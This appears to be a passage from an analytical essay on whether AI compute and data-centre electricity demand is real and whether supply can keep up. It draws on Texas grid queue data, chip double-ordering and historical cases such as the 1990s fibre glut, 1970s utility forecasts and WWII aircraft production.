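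One company can therefore grow faster than the total supply for a while. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will use about 80% of the total within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the factories and data centres do, and the lead times in the table would start to limit their growth.

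Worldwide figures are a better test, and so far they are inconclusive. New computing capacity has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Demand seems to be growing much faster. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that the world's capacity to serve tokens, the fragments of text that AI models process, is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. If that continues, companies that want to rent chips will have to wait or outbid other customers, and the zero in the first row of the table will be out of date.

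### What a government could speed up

Edelman and Ho thought that a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might shorten lead times. Two months earlier, Berg and Ho (2025) had examined such a project in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* They assumed that the United States would pool private AI chips and spend $244 billion a year, which they calculate is the same share of GDP that NASA received at the peak of Apollo. By the end of 2027, the project could train a model with about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. It would need the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips and 7.4 GW of power for the whole site.

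Berg and Ho think that a state could hurry the chips much more than the power plants. Colossus took just over four months, when 16 months would have been very impressive for a similar project. Power plants above 3 GW have historically taken around five years. They still conclude that it would be some time before power limited the project, because the project would not have to build its power supply from scratch. Developers already planned to open 8.8 GW of gas plants in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to have its own orders filled first.

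Much of that gas capacity was meant for data centres, so the project would get its electricity early partly by making other AI companies wait. Pooling the chips would likewise add nothing to the world's stock of compute, though Berg and Ho estimate that it would bring the largest training run forward by about a year even if nobody built anything extra. The project would also have little chance of adding new gas plants by the end of 2027, because the wait for turbines is long.

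Some of the work also has to be done in order, no matter who pays for it. Before a very large training run, engineers do smaller experiments and trial runs to find problems, and each takes time. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

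## The view that the demand is overstated

Both the optimists and the analysts who expect delays mostly accept that AI companies want far more compute than they have. Others doubt that this demand is real, which is the first premise of the argument that demand creates supply. Utilities forecast electricity use partly from developers' connection requests, and developers request far more than they intend to build. If the doubters are right, much of the expected shortage will disappear even if no new supply is built.

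### One data centre, several requests

Phantom demand consists of duplicate or speculative orders and connection requests that will never become real use. *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025), a study by the consultancy London Economics International for an environmental group, describes how it builds up. Suppose a developer wants one 500 MW data centre and has not chosen a site.

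1. The developer asks utilities in Virginia, Ohio and Georgia for a connection, to compare their prices and dates.
2. Each utility adds 500 MW to its list of possible customers. None of them can see the others' lists.
3. The Virginia and Ohio utilities belong to the same regional grid, PJM, which adds up their figures and expects 1,000 MW.
4. An analyst who adds up the regions finds 1,500 MW of new demand, three times what the developer will build.

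Utilities often discount early requests before including them in a forecast. But if a developer files the same 500 MW request with three utilities and each counts it at half its size, the national total is still 750 MW. Utilities also have little to base the discount on, because large data-centre requests are so recent.

Filing a connection request costs little compared with the revenue from connecting early. Based on Pandey and colleagues' revenue estimates, opening a 200 MW site six months early brings in at least $1 billion, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of that is worth $1 million in revenue. A former Texas utility commissioner quoted by London Economics International said that when a place in the queue costs so little, "you'll buy queue positions all day long." Strict contract terms do little to discourage these requests, because the developer signs a binding contract only after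 the utility has worked out the cost and the connection date. Longer queues lead to more speculative requests, because developers want a place before they know whether they need it.

A regulated utility that owns its power plants has little reason to object, because it earns an approved return on what it invests and its other customers bear most of the cost if the new demand never comes.

Nobody has a good count of the real projects. In informal remarks, a former Google engineering director said there were five to ten times as many requests as data centres being built, and the president of a shale gas producer said they expected only 10% of announced projects to go ahead.

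### The Texas queue

In September 2024, ERCOT was tracking 56 GW of requests from large electricity users, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). By October 2025 it was tracking 205 GW. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) reports that requests from data centres alone came to 143.5 GW that month, while the record for total demand on the grid was about 85.5 GW. (Works in Progress gives an unofficial 85.9 GW, from August 2024.) By August 2026 the requests had reached 474 GW, about 90% of them for data centres, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

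Most of these projects were at a very early stage. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* breaks down the April 2026 total of 445.8 GW.

| Stage | Requests (GW) |
|---|---|
| No engineering study submitted to ERCOT | 321 |
| ERCOT reviewing the studies | 93.7 |
| Planning requirements met | 22 |
| Approved to switch on but not yet operating | 3.2 |
| Operating | 5.9 |

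Only 1.3% of the total was operating, but that makes the problem look worse than it is. A data centre takes two or three years to design, permit and build, so most of the projects that joined the queue in 2025 could not have been running by April 2026 even if all were genuine. The 321 GW without a study is stronger evidence that demand is overstated, because a developer who means to build soon needs a study.

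Actual electricity use has grown much more slowly than the queue. Data-centre demand in Texas rose 15.5% between January 2025 and January 2026, according to ERCOT figures cited by the law firm Seyfarth. *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026), from the EIA, the American government's energy statistics agency, reports a new peak of 91.1 GW for the whole grid, 6% above the 2023 record.

Even a severe discount leaves a great deal of demand. If developers build only a tenth of the 474 GW, Texas will need another 47 GW, about half its record peak. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Texas has 474GW of data centre requests and no idea how many* that data-centre requests nationwide exceed 700 GW, over half of the country's generating capacity. A tenth of those requests is 70 GW, a huge expansion by historical standards but less than the 84 GW that Ontiveros and colleagues expect American data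 centres to add in 2030 alone. Whether the boldest forecasts are plausible therefore depends on the size of the discount, and the queue doesn't show how large it should be.

### Double-ordering chips

Chip buyers can create phantom demand in a similar way when delivery times stretch. A company that uses 1,000 chips a quarter needs 1,000 on order at any time if delivery takes one quarter. If delivery slows to four quarters, it needs 4,000 on order to keep receiving 1,000 a quarter. Worried that its supplier may fail to deliver on time, it places the same order with a second supplier and plans to cancel whichever is slower. The suppliers now have orders for 8,000 chips from a customer that still uses 1,000 a quarter.

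Orders fall just as sharply when the shortage ends. Once delivery takes one quarter again, the company cancels the 4,000 duplicates and still has three quarters' worth of excess chips on order with the remaining supplier. It may order nothing for nine months while still using 1,000 chips a quarter. Chip makers that expanded to fill the orders for 8,000 chips are left with idle factories.

An AI company with only one acceptable chip supplier can still cause double-ordering. It might ask three cloud companies for the same computing capacity, and each might order chips to win the contract. A long order book is therefore weak evidence of demand unless the buyers have paid in advance or cannot cancel.

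### Checking the forecasts against chip output

London Economics International compared the electricity forecasts with the number of chips the world could make. It added up the forecasts of grid operators and utilities covering 77% of American electricity, using the low end of any range, and found that data centres would add 57 GW of demand from 2025 to 2030. It then worked out how many AI chips that much power would run, after allowing for cooling, storage and networking. It estimated that the chips made worldwide over those six years would use only 63 GW.

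The United States would therefore need more than 90% of the world's new supply, although it buys slightly less than half of the world's chips today. The consultancy concluded that developers were asking for more data centres than they planned to build.

This result depends on the assumption that AI chip output grows 10.7% a year, which the consultancy thought generous because chip output had grown 6.1% a year over the previous decade. At 10.7%, the 63 GW is equivalent to chips for about 8 GW in 2025, rising to 13 GW in 2030. But Ontiveros and colleagues expected American data centres alone to add 21 GW in 2026. The American share would fall to half if chip output, measured by the power the chips use, grew by a little over a third each year. Epoch AI's figure of 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power, divided by the 1.34-fold gain in efficiency, implies growth of nearly 90% a year. AI chip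 output can also grow faster than the rest of the chip industry, because factories can switch logic production from other customers to AI.

Even if the chip limit is correct, it does not prove that the requests were false. Developers could all have paying customers and still be unable to build everything by 2030 because they were waiting for chips. The scoring rule would label the forecast "late" in that case, but "untested" if the demand was phantom.

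### Lovins on excessive forecasts

Amory Lovins, a physicist known for his work on energy efficiency, makes a broader case against the forecasts. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (2025), he warns of a "12-figure overbuild", meaning hundreds of billions of dollars spent on unneeded power plants and data centres. He compares the forecasts to the American coal industry's claim in 1999 that information technology would need half the country's electricity by 2020. In *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts*, the energy researcher Koomey likewise says that analysts have for decades overestimated the energy use of information technology.

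Lovins argues that forecasters extend trends from a few unusual places, such as Northern Virginia, to the whole country. American electricity use fell in 2023 and rose 2% in 2024, while the share going to data centres rose only from 4.4% to 4.5%. He thinks data centres could plausibly account for about a quarter of the growth in American electricity use over the rest of the decade, while others often project half to three-quarters.

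He also says that AI's electricity needs are the product of several quantities nobody can predict, including how many people will pay for AI services and how much power each service will use. He estimates that AI's technical efficiency roughly quadruples every year, so if demand for AI services also quadrupled every year, electricity use would not rise.

Demand seems to have grown faster than that. Epoch AI reported an estimate that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, and at that rate the electricity needed to serve them would still grow 2.5-fold a year. The 2024 figures are also a weak test of forecasts for 2030, because many of the largest AI sites had not yet opened. In *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy*, Carter, King and colleagues (2026) examined a case in which American data-centre demand grows 30% faster through 2030 than in their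 2025 outlook, because construction had sped up.

Lovins's strongest point is about who pays if the forecasts are wrong. He wants state regulators to make developers guarantee their power payments with a bond or insurance policy. An insurer would charge more to cover a riskier project, so the price would show how likely the insurer thought the developer was to default.

### Making requests expensive

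Utilities have begun to ask for money, although few go as far as Lovins proposes. Several charge large customers for a minimum share of the capacity they reserve, whether they use it or not. London Economics International found minimums from 50% to 85%. A company that needs 500 MW can reserve 1,000 MW at no extra charge under a 50% minimum, but only about 590 MW under an 85% minimum. Commitments range from one year to as long as 30 years in some proposals.

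The utility AEP Texas asks for proof of financing, money for construction, control of the site and a list of overlapping requests elsewhere. By early 2026 its customers had contracted for 41 GW of new demand through 2030, 88% of it for data centres, including cryptocurrency miners. These contracts are much firmer evidence of demand than a place in the queue, but AEP warns that the dates depend on the resources available.

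ERCOT considered reducing its forecast using a "realization rate", the share of past projects that had switched on as expected. It chose instead to plan for the projects that qualify for Batch Zero, a new process that studies many large projects together. To qualify, a developer needed existing engineering studies and, by 10 July 2026, a computer model of how the site would respond to disturbances on the grid. According to ERCOT (2026), about 205 GW was eligible. Another 315 projects, totalling 274 GW, had no qualifying study, and 47 projects, totalling 20 GW, had not submitted a model.

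The new rules therefore excluded more than half of the requested capacity, but the remaining requests still totalled more than twice the state's record demand. Governor Greg Abbott then ordered an audit of every data-centre project, which ERCOT aimed to finish by December 2026 (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*).

Stricter rules can also delay genuine projects. A utility that waits for a signed contract before ordering transformers protects its other customers from paying for equipment nobody uses, but it starts work later. Like the cautious producers, it then builds only for the demand it can see.

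### Demand that buyers pay for

The main reply to the doubters is that AI companies are now paying more for compute. Older chips normally lose value as better ones arrive, yet rents rose in early 2026, and AI companies signed the long contracts Patel described for the H100, which Nvidia introduced in 2022. Anthropic has also committed money by renting Colossus 1, and OpenAI by budgeting $50 billion for compute in 2026.

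Some buyers have also committed to pay for power. For Meta's Hyperion site, the utility Entergy Louisiana is adding three gas units totaling about 2.26 GW and up to 1.5 GW of solar. Xie, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* that Meta has agreed by contract to cover what the utility needs to earn on them. A speculative developer would be unlikely to sign such a contract.

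Many of the buyers can also absorb the losses if they overestimate demand. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, notes that profitable technology companies with large cash flows are making much of the investment, whereas heavily indebted newcomers built much of the fibre network that led to the telecoms crash around 2000. He also warns that AI revenue may grow more slowly than investors expect. An AI company can pay high rents with investors' money for several years, so high rents are not proof that revenue from its customers will cover the cost.

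This evidence is enough to reject the idea that present demand is mostly phantom, but it is much weaker for demand in 2030. Growing queues and order books cannot settle whether demand is overstated, because genuine buyers also order early and in several places during a real shortage. Other measurements would differ between the two cases.

| Evidence | If the demand is real | If it is overstated |
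|---|---|---|
| Rents for older chips as new data centres open | Stay high | Fall |
| Power used at finished sites | Close to the amount reserved | Far below it |
| Sites that a developer gives up | Another buyer takes them | They stay empty |
| Requests after a utility asks for deposits | Most developers pay | Most withdraw |

London Economics International counted Microsoft's 2025 decision to pause three data centres in Ohio as evidence that demand was weaker than it looked. The pause alone cannot show this, since a company can drop one site and build at another. The pause would be better evidence if nobody else wanted the land and power, or if Microsoft's total capacity stopped growing.

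Unfinished projects are also hard to interpret without rental prices, which help show whether supply is late or demand has fallen short. The two- and three-year H100 contracts that Patel described in March 2026 will start to expire in 2028. Their renewal prices will show how much users still want a chip that will be six years old by then.

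## Did the forecast demand appear? Fibre, internet electricity and the power forecasts of the 1970s

The dispute over AI demand will take years to settle, but three earlier forecasts can already be checked. In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies laid fibre-optic cable for internet traffic that they believed was doubling every 100 days. In 1999, two writers predicted that the internet would soon need half of US electricity. In the 1970s, American utilities planned power plants as if demand would keep growing by about 7% a year. In each case, demand on the forecast date was far below the forecast.

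### Internet traffic and the fibre boom

The claim about internet traffic was true for about two years. Until the mid-1990s the US National Science Foundation paid for the main American backbone, the long-distance links between regional networks, and kept exact records of its traffic. In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001), both at AT&T's research laboratories, added estimates for the commercial backbones that replaced it.

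| December | Traffic on US internet backbones (terabytes a month) |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 1 |
| 1992 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |

Internet traffic grew 92-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, as the web spread, which is a doubling every 112 days. Before and after those two years it doubled about once a year.

People kept citing the faster figure after the growth spurt had ended. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* reports that an industry association traced the figure to a February 1997 press release from WorldCom, the telecoms company that owned the large backbone operator UUNET. The US Department of Commerce repeated it in April 1998, relying on data that ended in 1996, and WorldCom was still making the claim in 2000. Late that year James Crowe, the head of Level 3, which was building its own fibre network, cited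 it to financial analysts as proof that fibre supply could not meet demand within the next few years.

Odlyzko's *Internet growth* used simple arithmetic to show that internet traffic could not have doubled every three months. At that rate, traffic would have grown 16-fold a year, or nearly 17 million-fold in the six years to the end of 2000. The backbone would then have carried about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night, for every internet user in the world. Most users had modems that ran at 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

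The better estimate was also public. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) put the growth at about 100% a year, and it was available to anyone who ordered fibre in 1999 or 2000. Many engineers already knew that the claim was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked network operators what they had believed at the time, and his summary describes veterans of the large networks who had known by the late 1990s. They kept quiet, partly out of loyalty to colleagues and partly because the claim helped them get money for expansion. When Odlyzko persuaded managers at AT&T's internet business that traffic was only doubling each year, many of them seemed disappointed. AT&T's own internet traffic was growing fourfold a year, so the lower figure meant that the company was gaining market share, but managers could win budgets more easily by arguing that it was falling behind.

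UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, had a different defence. In a November 2000 email, he agreed that traffic was doubling each year but wrote that UUNET's capacity had to double about every four months to keep up. Capacity does tend to grow faster than traffic, since users like fast, half-empty links. On the Swiss academic network's link to the United States, Odlyzko found traffic growing 88% a year and capacity 165%. O'Dell's figures imply growth of 100% and about 700%, a much wider gap.

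#### What the companies built

Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth* compares supply and demand on American long-distance networks from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001. Companies increased the miles of fibre fivefold, and equipment that sends many colours of light down one fibre raised each fibre's capacity about a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

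The fourfold figure follows from the mix of traffic. Most of the network did not carry the internet at all.

| Use of the network | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth a year | Size at end of 2001 (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Private lines and other company data | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

Investors therefore used the wrong growth rate for the internet and mistakenly applied it to the other nine-tenths of the network.

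The same table shows that if the internet had doubled every 100 days for those four years, as claimed, it would have grown about 25,000-fold and total demand about 2,500-fold, five times as much as potential capacity did. If it had doubled every four months, total demand would have grown about 400-fold and the fibre would have been roughly enough. But much of that capacity was in "dark" fibre, which carries nothing until its owner adds lasers and amplifiers. Nobody found out whether the makers of that equipment could have supplied 400 times as much, so the forecast shortage belongs under "untested because demand fell short".

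Supply was seriously tested once, in 1997. Odlyzko's correspondents told him that year's slowdown in traffic was partly due to a capacity shortage, because equipment makers lacked the technology to handle the load and local telephone companies were slow to provide connections. A burst of building followed in 1997 and 1998. When Britain's academic network doubled its capacity to the United States in May 1998, traffic rose by less than a third. When the Swiss network tripled its link that December, traffic spurted briefly, then returned to its usual growth. These small or brief increases suggest that the shortage had not held back much demand.

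Those two networks are also evidence against the belief that fibre would create its own demand. Jack Grubman, one of Wall Street's best-known telecoms analysts, wrote in the late 1990s that "capacity actually creates demand in this business." This belief reverses the argument that demand creates supply, and it allowed investors to treat any amount of building as safe.

#### How much of the fibre was in use

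By 2001 the newspapers were reporting tiny figures for the share of fibre in use. They measured different things.

| Estimate | Share in use | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Deseret News, 2001 | 5% | Fibre in the ground that is active |
| Merrill Lynch, 2001 | 3% | Average traffic as a share of available US capacity |
| TeleGeography, about 2003 | 1% | Channels in use as a share of all that the fibres could carry |

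The first figure comes from Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber optic lines*, which also reported that companies around the world had spent $35 billion on 100 million miles of fibre in two years. Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001) reported how Merrill Lynch had calculated its 3%. The bank had averaged traffic over the whole day, although peak data traffic might be 20 times higher, and had ignored the roughly 40% of capacity that carriers keep spare in case a cable breaks. Between 1985 and 1990, when nobody complained of a glut, the average had been about 15%. The TeleGeography figure combines two estimates reported by Laser Focus World, that carriers had lit 10% of the fibres and used 10% of the channels on those.

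A carrier can also have good reason to lay a cable of up to 432 fibres and light only a few, because digging the trench and buying the right of way cost far more than the glass. This makes all three percentages weaker evidence of waste, since they do not measure how much money the builders could have saved.

Prices are better evidence. According to the Richmond Fed, a fast link between Los Angeles and New York cost $1.8 million a year in 2000, $590,000 in 2001 and $194,000 in 2002. Under the scoring rule, an 89% fall in two years is what we would expect where demand has fallen short. The consultancy TeleChoice and its client Williams Communications, which went bankrupt in 2002, argued in *Is Fiber Glut Real?* that there was a glut on only three American routes and that more than 63% of routes between major cities were at or near capacity. However, they counted only fibre that carriers had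 already lit.

Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, objects that carriers often swapped or leased fibre among themselves, so one cable could appear on several companies' maps. Counting only the miles that each company owned, he found much more moderate expansion and no sign that strategic behaviour had led to too much physical building. This double counting resembles that of a single data centre in several utilities' queues, except that it inflated apparent supply rather than demand.

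#### Who paid for the fibre, and who used it

Investors and employees bore most of the loss. Telecoms companies owed $650 billion by mid-2001, according to InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?*, and Communications of the ACM reports more than 60 bankruptcies in the sector by 2002. Michael Powell, the chairman of the US telecoms regulator, told the Senate that nearly 500,000 people had lost their jobs and about $2 trillion of market value had disappeared in two years (Powell, 2002, *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace*).

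Global Crossing, which laid cables across the Atlantic, correctly forecast that traffic would double each year, but rivals added supply quickly enough to ruin it. It had expected them to have trouble getting the special cable, ships and permits. They got all three, and many entered the market because they believed traffic was growing even faster. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002.

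Customers gained from the cheap capacity. Odlyzko pointed out in *What caused the telecom crash* that total revenue from telecoms services kept rising through the crash. The collapse was in sales of equipment to carriers.

Some of the fibre was eventually used, but later than even the calmer forecasts had suggested. Merrill Lynch's analysts expected carriers to need more capacity in about two years, and Coffman and Odlyzko thought in 2001 that supply and demand might roughly balance within a few years. Carriers instead laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the decade. In April 2006, according to Network Computing's *VoIP Lights Up "Dark Fiber"* (2006), long-haul operators were beginning to light fibre that had been dark for years. It was 2011 before American installation reached its highest level since 2000. Some of the old fibre probably never carried a signal, because better fibre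 had come on the market. But carriers had often buried several empty ducts beside the one they filled, and could pull the new fibre through those without digging again.

### Half of America's electricity for the internet

Peter Huber and Mark Mills overestimated the internet's electricity use at the same time as telecoms companies were overestimating its traffic. In *Dig More Coal*, published in Forbes in May 1999, they estimated that the internet already used about 8% of American electricity, and all computers and related equipment about 13%. They thought it reasonable to expect half of the grid to be serving the digital economy within a decade. That forecast failed, as did the version Lovins cites, which had a deadline of 2020.

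The United States generated about 3,700 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1999. On Huber and Mills's figures, uses other than computers took 87% of that, or about 3,200. If those uses had stayed level and computers had grown to match them, the country would have needed about 6,400 terawatt-hours by 2009, when it actually generated about 3,950.

Their starting figures were the main problem. They assumed that a personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, when a typical machine and monitor used less than 200. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, checked the calculation in 1999 and concluded that it overstated the internet's electricity use about eightfold. A later survey by the laboratory found that all US office and network equipment used about 2% of the country's electricity. If the internet's real share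 was 1%, it would have had to grow fiftyfold to reach half the grid, rather than the roughly sixfold implied by a starting share of 8%.

Koomey's group and others at the laboratory went on to measure data centres, the part of the internet whose electricity use was growing fastest. American data centres used nearly 90% more electricity in 2005 than in 2000. Their use rose 24% over the next five years and about 4% between 2010 and 2014. In 2014 they used about 1.8% of the country's electricity. Masanet, Koomey and colleagues (2020) estimated that data centres worldwide did about six and a half times as much computing in 2018 as in 2010 with 6% more electricity. Servers became more efficient, and operators put several customers' work on each one, so fewer sat idle. Operators also moved work from office server rooms to large sites that wasted less power on cooling.

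Demand for computing did grow on a large scale, but the forecast demand for electricity did not follow. It is fairer to call this case untested than to count it as one where supply came through substitution, with efficiency taking the place of power plants. Huber and Mills had forecast electricity use but gave no quantity of computing to compare with the outcome, and efficiency improved because operators wanted lower bills and fewer machines, not because power was short.

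The forecast affected what companies built, although nobody can separate its influence from that of general optimism about the internet. When the turbine boom collapsed, the power companies that had ordered gas turbines with the internet in mind lost money, and so did their lenders.

The flat period eventually ended. Lawrence Berkeley's 2024 study estimated that data centres used 4.4% of American electricity in 2023 and could use as much as 12% by 2028. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Load Growth Irrational Exuberance Crashes into DeepSeek* quotes the study. The article appeared in early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that reportedly needed as little as 2% of the usual chips and energy. It argued that DeepSeek had demolished the case for urgently building gas plants, though it conceded that cheaper AI would probably raise electricity use in the long run.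 The largest technology companies did not cut back, and their spending was still climbing in 2026. Efficiency gains offset the growth of computing in the 2010s, but they may not do so again.

Mills now directs the National Center for Energy Analytics, whose forecasts for AI are much more modest than the one he made in 1999. The center expects AI and other digital uses to need 75 to 100 GW of new generation by 2030, most of it gas-fired, and up to 1,000 terawatt-hours more electricity a year by the early 2030s. Even 1,000 terawatt-hours would be about a fifth of total American electricity, including the increase, compared with the half he forecast in 1999.

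The evidence is also better than it was in 1999. Builders are putting up single sites that need more than 300 MW, and utilities can meter how much power those sites use, whereas Huber and Mills multiplied guesses about millions of small machines. The centre also says that the hopes of the dot-com boom "were all realized and exceeded in the subsequent years". That is true of internet traffic but not of the internet's electricity use, and the traffic came too late for many of the companies that had laid the cables.

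### The utilities' falling forecasts

The utilities of the 1970s had far better records to forecast from than the internet's promoters did. American electricity generation grew by about 7% a year between 1960 and 1973, a rate that doubles output every ten years. Growth had been steady for long enough that planners could extend the trend and expect to be right. Bigger power plants made electricity cheaper, which encouraged people to use more of it, and the utilities then built bigger plants.

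That cycle broke after the oil crisis of 1973. Fuel and construction costs rose, electricity became more expensive, and the economy slowed, but the forecasts changed much less quickly. Each year the National Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry body, added up the regional utilities' ten-year forecasts. On one chart, the lines spread out like a fan, with each year's forecast lower than the last and still too high. Nelson and Peck (1985) examined the series in *The NERC Fan*.

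According to government statistics, the country generated about 1,860 terawatt-hours in 1973. Growth of 7% a year would have raised that to about 3,660 in 1983, but actual generation that year was about 2,310, or 63% of the projected amount. Generation reached 3,660 in about 1999, 16 years later than the trend implied, this time because demand grew more slowly than forecast.

Even a forecaster who updates every year can produce such a fan. Suppose that demand growth falls from 7% to 2.2% a year, roughly its actual average over that decade, and stays there, and that each year a planner forecasts that demand will grow over the next ten years at its average rate over the last ten.

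| Years since growth slowed | Growth the planner expects | Ten-year forecast is too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.0% | 58% |
| 1 | 6.5% | 51% |
| 5 | 4.6% | 26% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 0% |

Each forecast is lower than the one before, and the planner takes ten years to adjust fully to a change that happened at the start. Real forecasters also had to decide whether each poor year was a temporary recession. Because a utility has to commit to a large plant many years before it needs the power, most of the orders that turned out to be unnecessary followed the early, highest forecasts.

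Utilities responded by cancelling plants. They abandoned more than 100 nuclear reactors, close to half of all those ever ordered in the United States, including every one ordered after 1973. Weak demand was one cause, but interest rates were also high, costs had multiplied, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania brought stricter safety rules.

Electricity demand fell short of the forecasts, which makes it hard to say whether supply would have kept up. Many reactors were running years late, as much because of permits and construction as because of demand, and those delays could have caused shortages if demand had kept growing at 7% a year. Instead, by the early 1980s American generating capacity exceeded peak demand by more than a third, when planners usually wanted a margin of about a fifth. This case is therefore also "untested", because neither the spare capacity nor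 the cancelled reactors show whether enough power plants would have been ready on time if the forecast demand had appeared.

People who had taken no part in the forecast helped pay for the mistake. State regulators usually let a utility recover part of what it had spent on an abandoned plant from its customers, and its shareholders bore the rest. In the Pacific Northwest, the Washington Public Power Supply System, a public agency, started five reactors and finished one. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the unfinished ones, then the largest municipal default in American history, and the bondholders lost much of their money. Electricity customers across the region kept paying for the other two through their bills.

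## How fast producers expanded when the demand was real

In the three forecasts above, demand fell so far short that nobody found out whether supply could have kept up. In the next four cases, buyers wanted rapid expansion and paid for it, at least for several years. They bought mostly factory-made goods, such as power-plant machinery, aircraft and solar panels, so the argument that demand creates supply should be strongest here.

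### Fifty years of cheaper electricity

According to government statistics, American utilities generated about 39 times as much electricity in 1970 as in 1920.

| Year | Generation by US utilities (TWh) | Average growth over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 39 | |
| 1930 | 91 | 8.7% a year |
| 1940 | 142 | 4.5% |
| 1950 | 329 | 8.8% |
| 1960 | 756 | 8.7% |
| 1970 | 1,532 | 7.3% |

The industry's rule of thumb was that demand doubles every ten years. Planners using it would have expected 658 TWh in 1960 and, ten years later, 1,512 TWh in 1970. Utilities generated more than that both times. Works in Progress notes that households were buying air conditioners, refrigerators and washing machines. The average household price of electricity fell from about 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1920 to about 2 cents in 1970, while consumer prices nearly doubled.

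Richard Hirsh's history *Technology and Transformation in the American Electric Utility Industry* (1989) attributes much of the falling price of electricity to larger machines. By a common engineering rule, a machine with twice the output costs only about 50% more, and larger generating units also burned their fuel more efficiently. In 1900 a power plant turned less than 5% of the energy in its coal into electricity, and by the 1960s the average was about a third. The largest unit in the country was 208 MW in 1929, and utilities were installing 1,000 MW units by the late 1960s.

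Suppliers also had time because demand grew by 7% a year. Over the five years it might take to build a plant, demand rose by 40%, whereas AI compute growing 2.2-fold a year would rise about 52-fold in the same period. American utilities were regulated monopolies, so they could order early with little fear of a rival or a price collapse.

Hirsh argues that the technology was in trouble before the oil crisis. Manufacturers used to build a unit of a new size and watch it run for several years before designing the next one. After the Second World War, utilities wanted bigger units quickly and manufacturers competed to supply them, so designers began to extrapolate from machines that had barely started running. The largest units broke down far more often than smaller ones. New York's utility installed the first 1,000 MW unit in 1965, and it failed in the summer of 1970, when the city was already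 short of power. Efficiency also stopped improving, because hotter steam needed alloys that cost more than the fuel they saved.

Demand produced enough electricity for fifty years, but it could not make the machines improve indefinitely. Pressure to deliver contributed to the failures. Many utilities were slow to notice this limit on improvement and kept ordering large plants, believing that size would keep lowering costs. This made the excessive forecasts of the 1970s even more expensive.

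### American war production against its targets

In May 1940, after France fell, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 military planes. The economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets estimated that the country could not make that many, as Ilzetzki recounts in *Learning by Necessity* (2023). By August 1942 factories were making planes at a rate of 50,000 a year.

By then the targets had gone up. A month after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Roosevelt (1942) set goals for the next two years in *The Annual Message to Congress*. The table compares them with what factories delivered. The plane figures come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, part of the Army Air Forces' wartime statistics, and include planes that the United States paid for in Canada. The tank and ship figures come from official postwar totals.

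| | 1941 output | 1942 target | 1942 output | 1943 target | 1943 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All military planes | 19,445 | 60,000 | 47,675 | 125,000 | 85,433 |
| Bombers and fighters only | 8,540 | 45,000 | 23,414 | 100,000 | 53,367 |
| Tanks | 4,000 | 45,000 | 25,000 | 75,000 | 29,500 |
| Merchant ships (million deadweight tons) | 1.1 | 8 | 8.1 | 10 | 19.2 |

U.S. aircraft output more than doubled in 1942 but missed its target by a fifth. The total overstates the success, because 37% of the planes were trainers. Factories made only about half of the combat planes that Roosevelt had asked for in each year. The first twelve-month period in which output reached the 1942 target ended five months late for all planes and ten months late for bombers and fighters.

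U.S. aircraft production never reached the 1943 target of 125,000 planes a year. It peaked in March 1944 at an annual rate of 109,000. But by that spring factories were making more planes than the military could use, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, and the government began to cut production. It is therefore unknown whether factories could have reached the target later.

Roosevelt had not based these targets on an estimate of what industry could do, so missing them is weaker evidence against the argument than it seems. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, writes that the planners of 1942 and 1943 set goals well above what could be produced. Production grew rapidly for a few months, and Time's *U.S. At War* reported in 1942 that Roosevelt thought industry might beat his two-year total of 185,000 planes. Industry made 133,000 planes in those two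 years.

#### Why money was not enough

Donald Nelson, who ran the War Production Board, later wrote that the hardest lesson of 1941 was that "a lot of money was not enough". Factories were competing for the same metals, and nobody knew how much they needed. Military planners estimated that they would need 25,000 tons of copper for the first two years of a war with an army of 4 million. The real figure was nearly 1 million tons, according to Gropman.

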